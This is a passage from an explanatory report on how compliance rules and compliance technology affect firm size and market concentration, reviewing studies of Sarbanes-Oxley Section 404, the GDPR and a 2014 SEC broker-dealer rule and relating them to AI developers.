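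The comparison is unreliable if companies shrink on purpose to stay under the threshold. Dharmapala (2023) explains in *Estimating Firms’ Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* that Iliev therefore used each company's 2002 float to predict which side it would be on in 2004. No company could have adjusted its 2002 float to avoid a threshold that didn't exist yet. Iliev found that Section 404 raised audit fees by 98 per cent, which Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022) convert in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* to about $132,000 a year for a typical company near the threshold. The design is convincing for companies of that size in the rule's first year, but it can't show what the rule cost much smaller or larger companies, such as those worth $5 million or $5 billion.

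Ewens and colleagues treat the avoidance itself as evidence of what the rule costs. Their method works like this:

1. They use the years before the threshold existed to work out how many companies should have a float of each size.
2. In 2003 to 2007, too many companies are below $75 million and too few are above it. From the surplus they infer the largest company that still found it worth shrinking. Without the rule, its float would have been about $95 million.
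3. To get under the line, that company has to replace about $20 million of shares with debt. Using other researchers' estimates of the harm from carrying too much debt, they put the cost at $122,000 a year.
4. This company is indifferent between shrinking and complying, so complying must also cost it about $122,000 a year.

The cost is net of any benefit from complying, such as greater trust from investors. It covers both Section 404 and the earlier deadlines for filing accounts.

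Dharmapala also looked for companies clustering just below the $75 million threshold and found far less avoidance. Between 2003 and 2015, he found 151 more cases there than the 1,121 he would have expected. He estimates that companies reduced their floats by up to $1.2 million, compared with $20 million in the other study. Nearly all of the clustering happened by 2009.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the range of company sizes each study compares. Dharmapala assumes that the threshold affects only companies with floats between $66 million and $83 million, so a company that shrank from $95 million would have started outside his range. Ewens and colleagues compare a broader range, because share prices move and a cautious company will keep its float well below the threshold. They also scale up their estimate to allow for companies that couldn't adjust their float. This makes the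 estimate more sensitive to anything else that changed the sizes of public companies, although they found no similar gaps around sizes where no rule applied. Dharmapala also tried using the earlier years as his baseline and reached much the same conclusion.

The studies also disagree about the later years. Dharmapala found almost no crowding below the threshold from 2010 to 2015, while Ewens and colleagues estimated that crossing it cost a company $156,000 a year from 2008 to 2018. By then the threshold also determined how much a company had to disclose, which should have given companies another reason to stay below it.

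Dharmapala doesn't convert his result into a compliance cost, because nobody can directly observe what it costs a company to hold down its float. Little crowding could mean that compliance is cheap or that avoiding it is expensive. He still thinks the result casts doubt on claims that the burden is large. The published version of *Regulatory costs of being public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024) puts the total cost of three sets of rules at 4.3 per cent of the median public company's market value. That figure includes the costs of all future years, and Section 404 accounts for only part of it.

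Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2008), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, found that the exemption gave some companies a reason not to grow. These companies invested less and paid more out to shareholders, according to Dharmapala's summary of the published study. Ewens and colleagues, however, found more debt but no drop in investment. Weber and Yang (2016), in *The Debt-Equity Choice When Securities Regulations are Scaled by Equity Values*, found that exempt companies that raised money became 19.1 per cent less likely to issue shares, relative to similar companies without the exemption, and turned to debt instead.

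If companies stay under the exemption's threshold only by replacing equity with debt, the exemption distorts their finances but not their products. If they cut investment, it also holds back the small companies it was supposed to help. There is better evidence that companies replace equity with debt, but a young company without steady income can't easily borrow, so it may have to cut investment to stay under the threshold.

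### Companies that left the stock market

A company can avoid Sarbanes-Oxley altogether by taking its shares off the public market. GAO counted 143 companies that did so in 2001 and 245, or 2 per cent of public companies, in 2004. *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and firms' going-private decisions* (Engel, Hayes and Wang, 2007) also found that companies did this more often after the act passed. But private investors also had plenty of money in those years, and the stock market was weak, so a before-and-after comparison can't show that the law caused the rise.

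A RAND study allowed for these other causes by comparing American companies with foreign ones, which the act mostly didn't cover. *SOX and Going-Private Decisions* (Kamar 2009) describes this method, called difference-in-differences. The researchers looked at acquisitions of public companies and measured the share made by private rather than public buyers. For example, if that share rose by 10 percentage points in the United States and 5 abroad, the researchers would attribute only the 5-point difference to the act, because the foreign rise shows what would probably have happened without it.

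Gates and Leuschner report that the tendency to go private rose by 53 per cent among US companies worth less than $15 million in the first year after the act. By the second year it was back to roughly its old level. Larger companies showed little change. RAND (2006) concluded that the law had probably pushed companies poorly adapted to the new scrutiny out of public markets.

Those tiny companies didn't have to comply with Section 404 in that first year, and no company their size ever had to get the auditor's attestation. They can't have left because of what Section 404 was costing them at the time. They may have expected to pay later, since the permanent exemption was still eight years away, or they may have disliked other parts of the act, such as its tougher rules on disclosure and boards. In either case, software that made the attestation cheaper might not have kept them from leaving.

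Ewens and colleagues studied 4,217 public companies from 1995 to 2017 and found that higher regulatory costs did not make them more likely to go private. This finding and the RAND result could both be right, though they seem to conflict. Ewens and colleagues assign each company the cost of the rules that apply to it, so an exempt company has no attestation cost. A one-year jump in the number of the smallest companies going private would also be hard to detect in more than two decades of data.

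They suggest that companies also stayed public because much of the expense of complying comes from setting up controls at the start, and leaving doesn't recover that money. A private company considering going public can still avoid the expense. Among 21,066 companies with venture capital funding, a typical increase in regulatory costs (one standard deviation) was associated with a 7 per cent lower chance of going public in a given year.

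Even for those newcomers, Sarbanes-Oxley made little difference. Ewens and colleagues estimate that without it, their average chance of going public each year after 2000 would have been 0.96 per cent instead of 0.95. About 82 per cent of them would have been small enough for the exemption. Removing all the costs the study measured would have raised the chance to 1.4 per cent, reversing only 7.4 per cent of the fall since the 1990s.

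If compliance software works the same way, it should help companies more if they are still deciding whether to enter than if they have already paid to comply. But an exemption can leave the software little cost to save, as the revenue threshold in the state AI laws does for companies below it.

### Software that monitors controls

In 2010 Masli and co-authors published a study of companies that had installed software to monitor their internal controls. Such software can check, for example, that one person entered each payment and another approved it, whereas an auditor might test only a few dozen payments. Companies that installed it were less likely to have material weaknesses, which are faults in the controls serious enough to let a significant error into the accounts. Their audit fees also rose less than other companies' fees, and their audit delays were shorter.

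This comparison comes much closer to measuring the software's effect than the delisting studies do, because the companies with and without the software were under the same law. But the companies chose whether to buy it, and one with a capable finance department is more likely both to install good software and to have sound controls and a quick audit even without it.

Selection of this kind can make software look effective even if it does nothing. Suppose 10 per cent of well-run companies and 30 per cent of badly run ones have a material weakness. If 80 per cent of the companies that buy the software are well run, 14 per cent of buyers will have a weakness. If only 40 per cent of the companies that don't buy it are well run, 22 per cent of them will have one. The software would appear to have cut the rate of material weaknesses by more than a third.

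Selection could also make the software look worse than it is, because a company that expects a bad audit has more reason to buy it. Researchers can control for a company's size, profits and past problems, but its accountants' competence is harder to measure.

Even if the whole benefit is real, small companies may not have gained most. Companies below $75 million had no attestation for the software to speed up. Above that line, large companies seem better placed to benefit. One study that GAO reviewed found that they could afford more sophisticated control systems, which reduced the auditors' work and fees. At smaller companies, auditors may have to do more of the testing themselves. The large companies' position resembles that of an AI developer that builds its own compliance tool and spreads the cost over many releases.

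New software can also raise costs at first, because the auditor has to test it. Financial executives told GAO that this made the first year's audit more complicated and expensive. In recent years companies have invested heavily in technology for Section 404, including AI, but Protiviti's surveys show that internal compliance costs stayed roughly flat from 2016 to 2023. Protiviti credits outsourcing and cheaper labour abroad for keeping costs down, and expects savings from software as the systems mature.

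The amount of audit work may also have grown. A member of one company's audit committee told GAO that the hours auditors spent testing its controls had risen from 3,000 in 2012 to 8,000 in 2024, and its fees from about $900,000 to $3 million. The member blamed the board that oversees auditors for asking for more. Board officials replied that the standard hadn't changed since 2007 and that they were applying it as before. If the member is right, the work grew without the new legislation that Chang expects cheaper compliance to bring.

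Half of the cost may be out of the software's direct reach in any case. GAO's analysis of a 2013 study suggests that auditors' fees made up almost half of what companies spent on Section 404, among those that needed an attestation. If software halved a company's internal costs and left the fee alone, the total would fall by only about a quarter. (A later US rule for broker-dealers gives a cleaner test of compliance technology, since it forced some firms to invest.)

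### What the exemption costs in reliability

An exemption saves a small company money immediately and needs no software, but it may make the company's accounts less reliable. GAO looked at 100 cases from 2022 and 2023 in which companies had to correct published accounts. Of the 56 exempt companies, 41 (73 per cent) reported both ineffective controls and material weaknesses, compared with 26 of the 44 companies (59 per cent) that needed an attestation.

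That comparison is weak evidence against the exemption. With so few companies, the gap could well be due to chance. More importantly, all 100 companies had made errors, so the sample can't show whether exempt companies make them more often.

SEC figures in the same report are better evidence on that question. From 2014 to 2016, an average of 2.5 per cent of the smallest exempt companies had to make a material correction each year, compared with 2.7 per cent of mid-sized companies that needed an attestation. The rate was 4 per cent for emerging growth companies, which are also exempt, but they tend to be younger, so inexperience may explain some of their errors.

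A longer count by Audit Analytics, a data company, is less favourable to exempt companies, which accounted for 62 per cent of all corrections in 2023 but were only about half of the companies filing accounts. None of these comparisons shows how the same small companies would have fared with an auditor's attestation.

The attestation also misses many weak controls. GAO cites a study by Radu and Zanella of companies that corrected their accounts. Only 34 per cent had received a warning from the auditor about their controls while the accounts were wrong or in the year before. The rest had a clean opinion, which the auditor revised once the problem was public. An AI developer's audit could fail in the same way if the auditor mostly confirms that its procedures exist.

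Investors still seem to value an auditor's attestation. Several studies in GAO's review found that emerging growth companies sold their shares for less when they went public, or that their traders faced wider gaps between buying and selling prices. Investors demand better terms when they know less about a company. These companies also disclose less in other ways, so the missing attestation is only one possible cause. A challenger in AI that skips an outside audit to save the fee might likewise lose cautious customers.

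### How far this applies to AI developers

A company that leaves the stock market can keep selling the same products to the same customers. If all 245 companies that left in 2004 did so, their leaving didn't change the HHI of their industries. A frontier developer can't escape the state AI laws by going private, because those laws also apply to private companies. The delisting studies are therefore no basis for predicting how many AI developers would quit, or how many would stay if compliance were cheaper.

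Ewens and colleagues estimate, from an SEC survey, that when a company's public float is 1 per cent larger, its Section 404 costs are about 0.46 per cent higher. A company a hundred times larger would then pay about eight times as much. If AI compliance costs followed the same pattern with revenue, and a developer with $50 billion in revenue spent $20 million, one with $500 million would spend about $2.4 million, or 0.5 per cent of its revenue, compared with 4 per cent if the cost were fixed. Relative to revenue, the smaller developer's burden would still be twelve times as heavy, but automation could save it much less than if the cost were fixed. The cost of expert review of a model's safety might not follow this pattern, because it hardly depends on revenue.

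Avoidance also depends on what the threshold measures. Companies can hold down their public float by borrowing instead of selling shares, but Ewens and colleagues consider revenue much harder to manipulate. The $500 million revenue test in the state AI laws should therefore cause less avoidance than the $75 million float threshold did. It also gives challengers no reason to avoid selling shares, which matters for companies that rely on investors to pay for training.

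Compliance can also slow a company down without driving it out of the market. *SOX Section 404 and Corporate Innovation* found that companies subject to Section 404 produced fewer patents than companies that could delay compliance, and that other patents cited theirs less. The drop was larger at companies short of money. A challenger in that position might keep operating but fall behind the frontier, and a count of surviving companies would not show this. However, patents are a poor measure of progress in AI, and companies near the $75 million threshold had far smaller budgets than anyone training frontier models.

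Sarbanes-Oxley may have increased concentration more directly through companies that never went public. Research by Bova and colleagues (2014), cited by GAO, found that the costs of going public and complying with the act led some smaller private companies to sell themselves to a public company instead. Such a sale transfers the small company's products and staff to a larger one, which delisting doesn't do. A challenger that needs public investors to fund its next model could face the same choice, and cheaper compliance would make staying independent a little easier.

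## GDPR: market shares, exits and investment after a privacy law

A company can't avoid the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) by leaving the stock market, so in that respect the law is closer to AI regulation than Sarbanes-Oxley is. It covers firms anywhere in the world that process the personal data of people in the EU while offering them goods or services or monitoring them. Personal data includes cookies, small files that let a company recognise a returning browser. Firms must collect no more data than they need, report breaches, and let people see, correct and erase their data. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under the previous law, the maximum fine ranged from €12,000 to €600,000 across EU countries.

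The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016, but regulators could enforce it only from 25 May 2018, so researchers can compare markets just before and after that date. These comparisons measure the effect of the rule. Only one of the researchers' comparisons, between websites with and without consent software, comes close to measuring the effect of a compliance tool.

### Websites dropped their smaller suppliers

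A news site usually relies on outside vendors to sell advertising, count visitors, host videos and add sharing buttons. Each vendor that a page contacts can receive data about the visitor. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, used software to open more than 27,000 popular websites as a visitor from France would, and recorded which vendors each page contacted. They did this just before the GDPR deadline and 13 more times by early December.

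Within a week of the deadline, the average number of vendors per website had fallen 15 per cent, from 14.5 to 12.4, with most of the drop in the first few days. The 2023 journal version of *Privacy and Market Concentration* reports that the vendors' HHI rose 17 per cent over the same week, with market share measured as a vendor's share of all links between websites and vendors.

The index can rise even when every vendor loses customers. Suppose one large vendor has 60 websites and four small ones have 10 each, which gives an HHI of 4,000. If each vendor then loses 3 websites, the total number of links falls from 100 to 85, the large vendor's share grows from 60 to 67 per cent, and the HHI rises to about 4,770.

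Johnson and colleagues also calculated the index for each type of vendor:

| Type of vendor | HHI before | HHI a week after | Change after a week | Change by December 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All vendors | 146 | 171 | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| Advertising | 348 | 436 | +25.3% | +6.3% |
| Hosting | 1,892 | 1,936 | +2.3% | −1.5% |
| Audience measurement | 4,116 | 4,355 | +5.8% | −0.2% |
| Social media | 4,251 | 4,412 | +3.8% | −3.6% |

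The figure for all vendors is low partly because it combines services that don't compete, such as advertising exchanges and video hosts, into one market and counts each Google service as a separate vendor. Together, Google's services had 28.8 per cent of all links before the deadline and 31.9 per cent a week later. Counted as one firm, Google would have contributed about 829 points before and 1,018 after.

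Google and Facebook account for the whole increase. Without them, the HHI falls from 46 to 43, so the market among the other vendors became slightly less concentrated. Google contributes more than Facebook, since the HHI still rises by 18 per cent without Facebook but by only 3 per cent without Google. Both companies still lost customers. Google Analytics, which counts visitors, fell from 78 to 72 per cent of the websites, and Facebook fell from 50 to 45 per cent.

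Concentration didn't rise everywhere. It fell by almost 5 per cent among vendors of customer-service chat and among vendors of "native" advertising, which imitates the articles around it, but both markets are tiny.

### Why they kept the large ones

When a website used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and dropped one, it dropped the competitor's 98.9 per cent of the time. In social media, websites kept Facebook in 87 per cent of such cases. Johnson and Shriver, in *Data minimization & concentration*, a set of slides on the research, suggest an explanation with an old saying, "Nobody gets fired for choosing IBM." A manager who picks the best-known supplier is unlikely to get the blame if something goes wrong.

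The slides also list two other ways the law could have favoured large firms. Consumers might consent more readily to companies they know, and large firms have more resources for compliance. Neither explains the first week well. Concentration rose by 25 points both on websites that used consent software and on those that didn't, so consumers' choices probably weren't the cause. Websites had stopped using the small vendors, but hardly any vendors closed. The largest one to disappear from mainly European websites had been on only 101 of them.

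Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, explain that a website can share legal responsibility for what its vendor does with visitors' data, and that visitors can sue the website for the damage. A website that can't judge a vendor's practices can protect itself by dropping the vendor or by choosing a large one that can better afford a legal fight.

Fear of fines may also explain the size of the cuts. Websites with a small share of European visitors dropped about twice as many vendors as those with mostly European visitors. The websites with a small European share earned little from Europe, but a fine would depend on their worldwide revenue. The EU's AI Act also bases its maximum fines on worldwide turnover, so an AI company with few European customers has a similar reason to avoid any supplier it isn't sure of.

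Still, a website dropping two of its fourteen vendors will probably keep the most useful ones regardless of the law. Johnson and colleagues accept that the large vendors may simply have had better products. They had data on which vendors the websites kept, but nobody asked the websites for their reasons.

A company's large size doesn't always reassure customers. *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data* (2020), an earlier draft of the study by Peukert and colleagues, found that Facebook lost almost a tenth of its share of "like", "share" and login buttons on websites with European audiences. The draft links this loss to Facebook's reputation on privacy and to court cases about who is responsible for the buttons.

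### How long the change lasted

By the end of 2018, the average website had slightly more vendors than before the deadline, and the HHI for all vendors had returned to its pre-deadline level. Advertising, which regulators had criticised most, remained 6.3 per cent more concentrated. Only a third of the links that broke in the first week had come back by December, and websites mostly added vendors they hadn't been using before.

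The recovery may have happened partly because regulators issued no fines over websites' use of cookies until December 2020, when France fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million. Johnson and colleagues found that when enforcement seemed more likely, in autumn 2020 and spring 2021, websites again dropped vendors and concentration again rose. If AI companies' customers behave the same way, a law's effect on challengers may depend more on how likely enforcement seems than on what the text requires.

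The longer-run figures are less reliable than those for the first week. Websites had been adding vendors for years, including a 6 per cent increase in the year before the deadline, and Johnson and colleagues scanned them only once before the law took effect. The researchers also had no comparison group of similar websites unaffected by the law, because even American sites changed how they treated European visitors.

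Peukert and colleagues had a longer record, covering about 110,000 websites from a year before the deadline to six months after it, which let them account for existing trends. They found that Google's share rose by 0.3 percentage points from 29.7 per cent, and that the HHI rose by 16 points (1.7 per cent) from 951. With Google excluded, the HHI was about 70 and showed no clear change.

Both studies found that Google gained share, but they differ on how much. In the first week, its share in the French scans rose by 3.1 points, ten times as much as in the longer study. Much of the gap is probably due to timing, since the longer study's six-month average includes the recovery. The longer study also relied on scans from California, which would miss any changes that websites made only for European visitors, so its estimate may be too low for Europe. It is still the better guide to whether the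 shift lasted.

Google's gains were largest where vendors handle personal data. Its share rose by 1.4 points in analytics and 0.4 points in advertising, and fell by 1.1 points in video and audio players. This pattern suggests that the law contributed to Google's gains, as does the fact that piracy websites, which already ignore other laws, made no significant change to their vendors. However, browser changes may also have helped Google. Apple began to block some tracking in 2017 and tightened the block in September 2018, and a company with Google's engineers could adapt more easily than a small competitor.

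Later reviews add little new evidence on market shares. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) concludes that small firms' position worsened, but it relies on these same studies. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) concludes more cautiously that the GDPR may have increased concentration in online advertising, while the overall structure of web tracking stayed much the same. In mobile apps, *Before and after GDPR* (2021) found no large effect on how trackers were distributed across apps in the UK Google Play store.

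The market for privacy-compliance software itself became more concentrated. Websites' use of these vendors more than doubled by December 2018, and the market's HHI rose from about 3,800 to 6,000. This resembles a compliance tool with one powerful seller, but the HHI figures exclude vendors that entered after the law took effect, and only about one website in sixty had used such a vendor before then.

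### Apps that disappeared

Vendors kept operating after the deadline, but many apps apparently didn't. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store when the law took effect, and the number of new apps then fell by 47 per cent.

Their model resembles the entry condition for AI developers. The GDPR raises the cost of developing an app, because the developer has to document and protect data, and lowers expected revenue, because advertisers pay less for users they can't track.

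Suppose an app costs €10,000 to develop and would have earned €12,000 before the privacy law. If compliance adds €1,500 to the cost and losing data cuts revenue by €2,500, the developer would lose €2,000 and doesn't launch. Software that made compliance free would still leave a loss of €500. For an app that would have earned €13,000, the same software would turn a €1,000 loss into a €500 profit. Automating compliance would therefore bring back some of the missing apps, and how many depends on how much of the damage came from lost data.

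Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 app developers in Germany in October 2019. When asked about the challenges of complying with the GDPR, 85 per cent named administrative burdens and 48 per cent named additional costs. Among those who earned money from advertising, 38 per cent said their revenue had fallen. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had developed. The survey missed developers who had given up entirely, so it may understate the damage.

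A University of Oxford (2022) response attributes most of the exits to Google. In December 2017, Google had announced that it would start removing outdated apps, and it was getting better at detecting copies and other low-quality apps. Google's store lost more than 116,000 apps in one day about eight weeks before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, where the law also applied, had no comparable drop. It lost about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the law took effect, compared with 8 per cent in the period before.

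This makes one-third very doubtful as an estimate of the GDPR's effect. But Apple's store is an imperfect comparison. Apple charges developers $99 a year, while Google charges $25 once, so Apple's store had probably already lost many of the barely used apps that a new cost would drive out. The decline in Google's store also paused for about a month and resumed six days before the deadline, which fits the law's timing better.

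The fall in new apps is harder to dismiss. If Google had only been keeping out junk, the number of new apps reaching 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year should have stayed about the same. Instead, it fell nearly as much as the total. In 2018 Google also changed how its store ranks apps, which may have kept some good new apps from finding users. Janßen and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a rule that discourages entry also prevents some successes. The same is true of AI companies, few of which look like future frontier developers when they start.

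Their estimate that the GDPR reduces the value consumers get from apps by 32 per cent in the long run depends on the law having caused the whole fall in new apps. If Google's changes caused half of that fall, the loss due to the GDPR would be considerably smaller.

### Investors stayed closer to home

Because challengers in AI depend on outside money, the GDPR's effect on investors may matter more to them than its effect on apps. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared young technology companies in the EU with those in the United States before and after the deadline. Relative to the American companies, the European ones raised less money in total, in fewer and smaller deals. According to INFORMS, the journal's publisher, the later published version used more than two years of data from before the law and almost a year from after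 it, and also compared the EU with the rest of the world.

The comparison may exaggerate Europe's loss. If an investor moves $10 million from a Berlin start-up to one in Boston, the EU total falls by $10 million and the US total rises by $10 million, so the gap grows by $20 million. But American start-ups with European users also had to obey the GDPR. If investors avoided them too, the comparison would miss that part of the effect.

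Using data from 2014 to 2019, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* that US investors made fewer deals in the EU after May 2018. The decline was larger for newer companies and those whose business depends on data. US investors shifted towards companies nearer to them, and when they did invest in Europe, they more often joined a group led by a European investor. In a revised version, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) also found that established US investors less often led investor groups or invested alone.

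These investors seem to have behaved like the websites. They couldn't easily judge from abroad whether a young company was complying with a new law, so they left that judgement to someone closer or put their money elsewhere. Companies with a long record would have been easier to assess.

European challengers can't easily replace American money. Venture investment averages 0.2 per cent of GDP a year in the EU and 0.7 per cent in the United States, according to NBER's research summary *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment*. But the data end in 2019, before the AI boom. A fund that turned down a small advertising start-up in 2018 because of the GDPR might still invest in an AI developer whose potential profits are a thousand times larger.

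Johnson (2022) reviewed the economic studies of the GDPR in *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation* and found that most, though not all, document harm to firms. He warns that control groups are hard to find and that enforcement has varied.

### What a compliance tool could change

The GDPR could hurt small firms by raising their compliance costs, making customers and investors wary of them, and depriving them of data. Compliance software helps most with the costs. Peukert and colleagues cite industry estimates that the 500 largest US companies spent $7.8 billion on GDPR compliance, or about $16 million each, and that 350 large UK companies spent $1.1 billion, or about $3 million each. These figures don't separate paperwork from changes to products and systems. But the German survey suggests that paperwork was a real burden for small developers, so making it cheaper would probably have kept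 some apps in the store.

Automating compliance would have done less for the vendors that websites dropped in the first week. Suppose a small advertising vendor earns a website €1,000 a year more than the website could get from Google alone. The website expects a legal dispute to cost €200,000, and thinks using the small vendor raises the yearly chance of one from 0.2 to 1 per cent. The extra risk costs the website €1,600 a year on average, so it drops the vendor. Software that makes the vendor's compliance cheaper doesn't reduce this risk. To keep its customer, the vendor would have to pass on at least €600 of its savings to the website each year.

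A credible certificate might work better. If it led the website's owner to put the chance of a dispute with the small vendor at only 0.5 per cent, the extra risk would cost €600 a year, and keeping the vendor would be worthwhile. Google gains less from a certificate because customers already trust it, so certificates could narrow the gap even if every vendor had one. This is an inference from the websites' behaviour, as the studies above didn't test certificates.

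If every firm that buys the software passes, a cautious website owner learns nothing from the certificate. The certificate also doesn't give a small vendor the money to fight a lawsuit or compensate a customer, and Peukert and colleagues give having that money as one reason for choosing a large supplier.

Customers of AI companies may face less legal risk, depending on the law. The state laws on frontier AI put their duties on the developer, so a bank that uses a challenger's model isn't in violation if the challenger breaks the law. The EU's rules for high-risk systems put duties on both the developer and the organization that uses the system, which gives a hospital or an employer more reason to choose a supplier it trusts.

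Dropping one of fourteen website vendors is also much easier than replacing an AI model that a company has built into its work. An AI law is therefore unlikely to cause a sudden loss of customers like the one in May 2018. The harm to a challenger would come more slowly, as new customers chose an established developer and then found it hard to switch. A study that compared market shares a week or even six months after the law took effect could miss that harm.

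Compliance software helps least with the loss of data. The GDPR aimed partly to limit data collection, and a company with perfect paperwork still can't use data that people refuse to share. Research that Johnson and colleagues cite found that the price of an advertisement falls by about half when advertisers can't identify the user with a cookie. A large company can partly avoid this loss because it can ask its own users for consent, and because moving data between its own services is less risky than sharing it with another firm.

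Frontier developers with popular chatbots have the same advantage, because they can ask millions of users for permission to train on their conversations. A challenger with few users would have to get such data from someone else. Software could record every permission and check that the challenger respects it, but the challenger would still have few users of its own to ask.

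## Compliance technology and firm size: US broker-dealers and wage data

The GDPR studies recorded which vendors websites used and which apps disappeared, but they contain little information about what firms bought to comply. Better data exist for a 2014 rule for American broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers and for themselves. Researchers could track the brokers' software, hardware and profits, and which brokers bought other firms.

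### A rule for brokers that hold customers' assets

Carrying brokers hold their customers' money and securities. Other brokers pass their customers' assets to a carrying broker, so they have less opportunity to lose or steal them. In the late 2000s, investigators uncovered several large Ponzi schemes, which paid earlier investors with later investors' money, and the SEC set out to better protect customers' assets.

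Under the new rule, a carrying broker must report every year on whether its internal controls work, and an outside accountant must examine the report. A broker that doesn't hold customers' assets only has to explain why it is exempt, and the accountant does a lighter review (SEC announcement, 2013). At the end of 2011, only 292 of 4,709 brokers were carrying brokers, according to the SEC's *Broker-Dealer Reports* (2013).

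Charoenwong and colleagues compared carrying brokers with other brokers from 2010 to 2017 using difference-in-differences, the method RAND used for Sarbanes-Oxley. They attributed a change at carrying brokers to the rule only to the extent that it exceeded the change at other brokers.

This comparison works only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without the rule. That is not obvious, because carrying brokers had about 1,500 employees on average, ten times as many as the others. But the groups' technology purchases had followed similar paths before 2014, and the results for new software held up when the researchers matched brokers of similar size and business, and when they used banks as the comparison group instead.

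### What the brokers bought

Many carrying brokers had been running old in-house systems and struggled to show auditors how those systems produced their figures. The main purchase was enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which combines a company's accounts, operations and staff records in one system. It can show at any moment whether a broker has enough capital and is keeping customers' assets separate from its own.

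After the rule, carrying brokers without ERP software became 16 percentage points more likely to install it, relative to the other brokers. They also used 19 per cent more servers, and their technology budgets grew by 24 per cent. Their yearly profits fell by the equivalent of 14 per cent of their pre-rule capital, or about a third of the average profit.

Most of that burden fell on small brokers, which here means all but the largest tenth by number of employees:

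| Change at carrying brokers, relative to others | Small brokers | Large brokers |
|---|---|---|
| Technology budget | +29% | +4%, not clearly different from zero |
| Yearly profit, as a share of earlier capital | −21 points | no clear change |

The profit figure for small brokers is uncertain because only about 3 per cent of them were carrying brokers. The true change could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 43 points to a slight rise. The budget figures also come partly from a data company's estimates, which it bases on things like a firm's revenue and number of employees.

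Even so, the costs look much higher than the SEC had led brokers to expect. It forecast that carrying brokers would each spend 60 hours a year on the new report and that the others would each spend 7 hours on the exemption report. One commenter objected that managers, internal auditors and accountants would need far longer to gather the evidence, but the SEC kept its estimate.

At $100 an hour, 60 hours of work costs $6,000. For a small carrying broker with a technology budget of $450,000, roughly the median for all brokers, a 29 per cent rise is about $130,000 a year. The SEC's forecast covered only the time spent preparing the report, but brokers also needed systems to back up what they reported. The SEC estimated accountants' fees separately. An official estimate of the paperwork under an AI law could be too low because it also leaves out the systems needed to support the reports.

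The new technology doesn't seem to have replaced compliance staff. The share of jobs requiring data or software skills rose, while the share of traditional compliance jobs showed no clear change. Since the rule also added work, the software may have kept brokers from having to hire more people, but the study can't show this.

### Side benefits for other parts of the business

A broker that has organized its records for the regulator can also use them for other purposes. Carrying brokers became 3 percentage points more likely to have software for managing communications, and about 11 points more likely in any given year to add website tools for tracking and serving customers. Their purchases of software for payroll and job applications did not increase, which suggests that they weren't buying more of everything.

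The chance that a broker received at least one customer complaint in a year also fell by 4.4 percentage points relative to the other brokers, from an average of about 13 per cent. The complaints mostly concerned things the rule didn't cover, such as unsuitable investment advice, so better monitoring of employees is a plausible explanation.

Regulators or auditors might also have been watching carrying brokers more closely. Charoenwong and colleagues looked for signs of this and found few. For example, other complaints fell, but those involving fraud or theft, which should interest an auditor most, did not. Attention is hard to measure, though, and they don't rule out closer scrutiny.

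Small brokers avoided damages worth less than a tenth of their added technology spending. This comparison leaves out harder-to-measure gains, such as a better reputation, and the protection of customers' assets, which was the rule's purpose. Zachary Kowaleski, one of the researchers, says in Texas McCombs' *Regulatory Tech Costs Can Have Benefits, Too* that such technology is "not just a drain on the economy".

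The study uses simple notation to explain why a firm might buy useful software only after a rule forces it to buy something else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ERP system costs $1 million a year and that a tool for spotting problems with customers, which works only with the ERP system, costs another $50,000. The tool would reduce the cost of complaints by $100,000 a year for a small broker and by $1 million for a large one with ten times as many customers.

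Neither broker buys the two products voluntarily, because together they cost $1.05 million, more than either would save. Once the rule makes the ERP system necessary, both brokers add the tool, since it costs just $50,000 more. After savings, the rule costs the small broker $950,000 a year and the large one $50,000. A broker twenty times the size of the small one would save $2 million a year, so it would have bought both products before the rule existed.

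Real ERP systems cost more for larger firms, which narrows the gap. But Charoenwong and colleagues draw on earlier research to give two other reasons why large firms might gain more from the same records. Large firms have more customers to learn from, so their models for predicting fraud or profit should be more accurate, and they have more products to sell to each customer. The paper doesn't measure how much more large brokers gained from their data.

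An AI developer might benefit in a similar way. If it keeps searchable records of every training run and safety test for an auditor, its engineers can also use them to find faults and avoid repeating failed experiments. A developer that runs a thousand experiments a month would gain more than one that runs ten.

### Acquisitions and concentration

In 2014, large carrying brokers that already had good technology became about twice as likely to acquire another firm in a given year. Small brokers showed no such rise, and large ones with poorer technology became slightly less likely to make an acquisition.

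To have enough acquisitions to analyse, the researchers used a different definition of "large" in this part of the study, counting every broker with more than the median number of employees. The median broker in the full sample had only 11. They also counted purchases of investment advisers, which aren't necessarily competitors. Some buyers may therefore have been modest firms adding an adviser's office, so a doubling of acquisitions doesn't mean that very large firms were buying up struggling carrying brokers.

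Employees also moved from non-carrying brokers to carrying ones. The chance of such a move between a given pair of brokers rose by 23 per cent of the average rate of moves between any two brokers. Clients often follow their adviser, so the carrying brokers probably gained customers too.

The researchers measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), based on each carrying broker's share of all carrying brokers' employees in a county. The average HHI across all counties was about 3,500. In counties where carrying brokers employed an above-median share of the industry's workers, the HHI rose by 292.5 points relative to other counties, nearly three times the increase of 100 points that the US Department of Justice treats as significant in a merger. The number of carrying brokers per county fell by about 7 per cent, or roughly one broker for every two counties. Concentration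 didn't clearly change among non-carrying brokers, which the new duty didn't affect.

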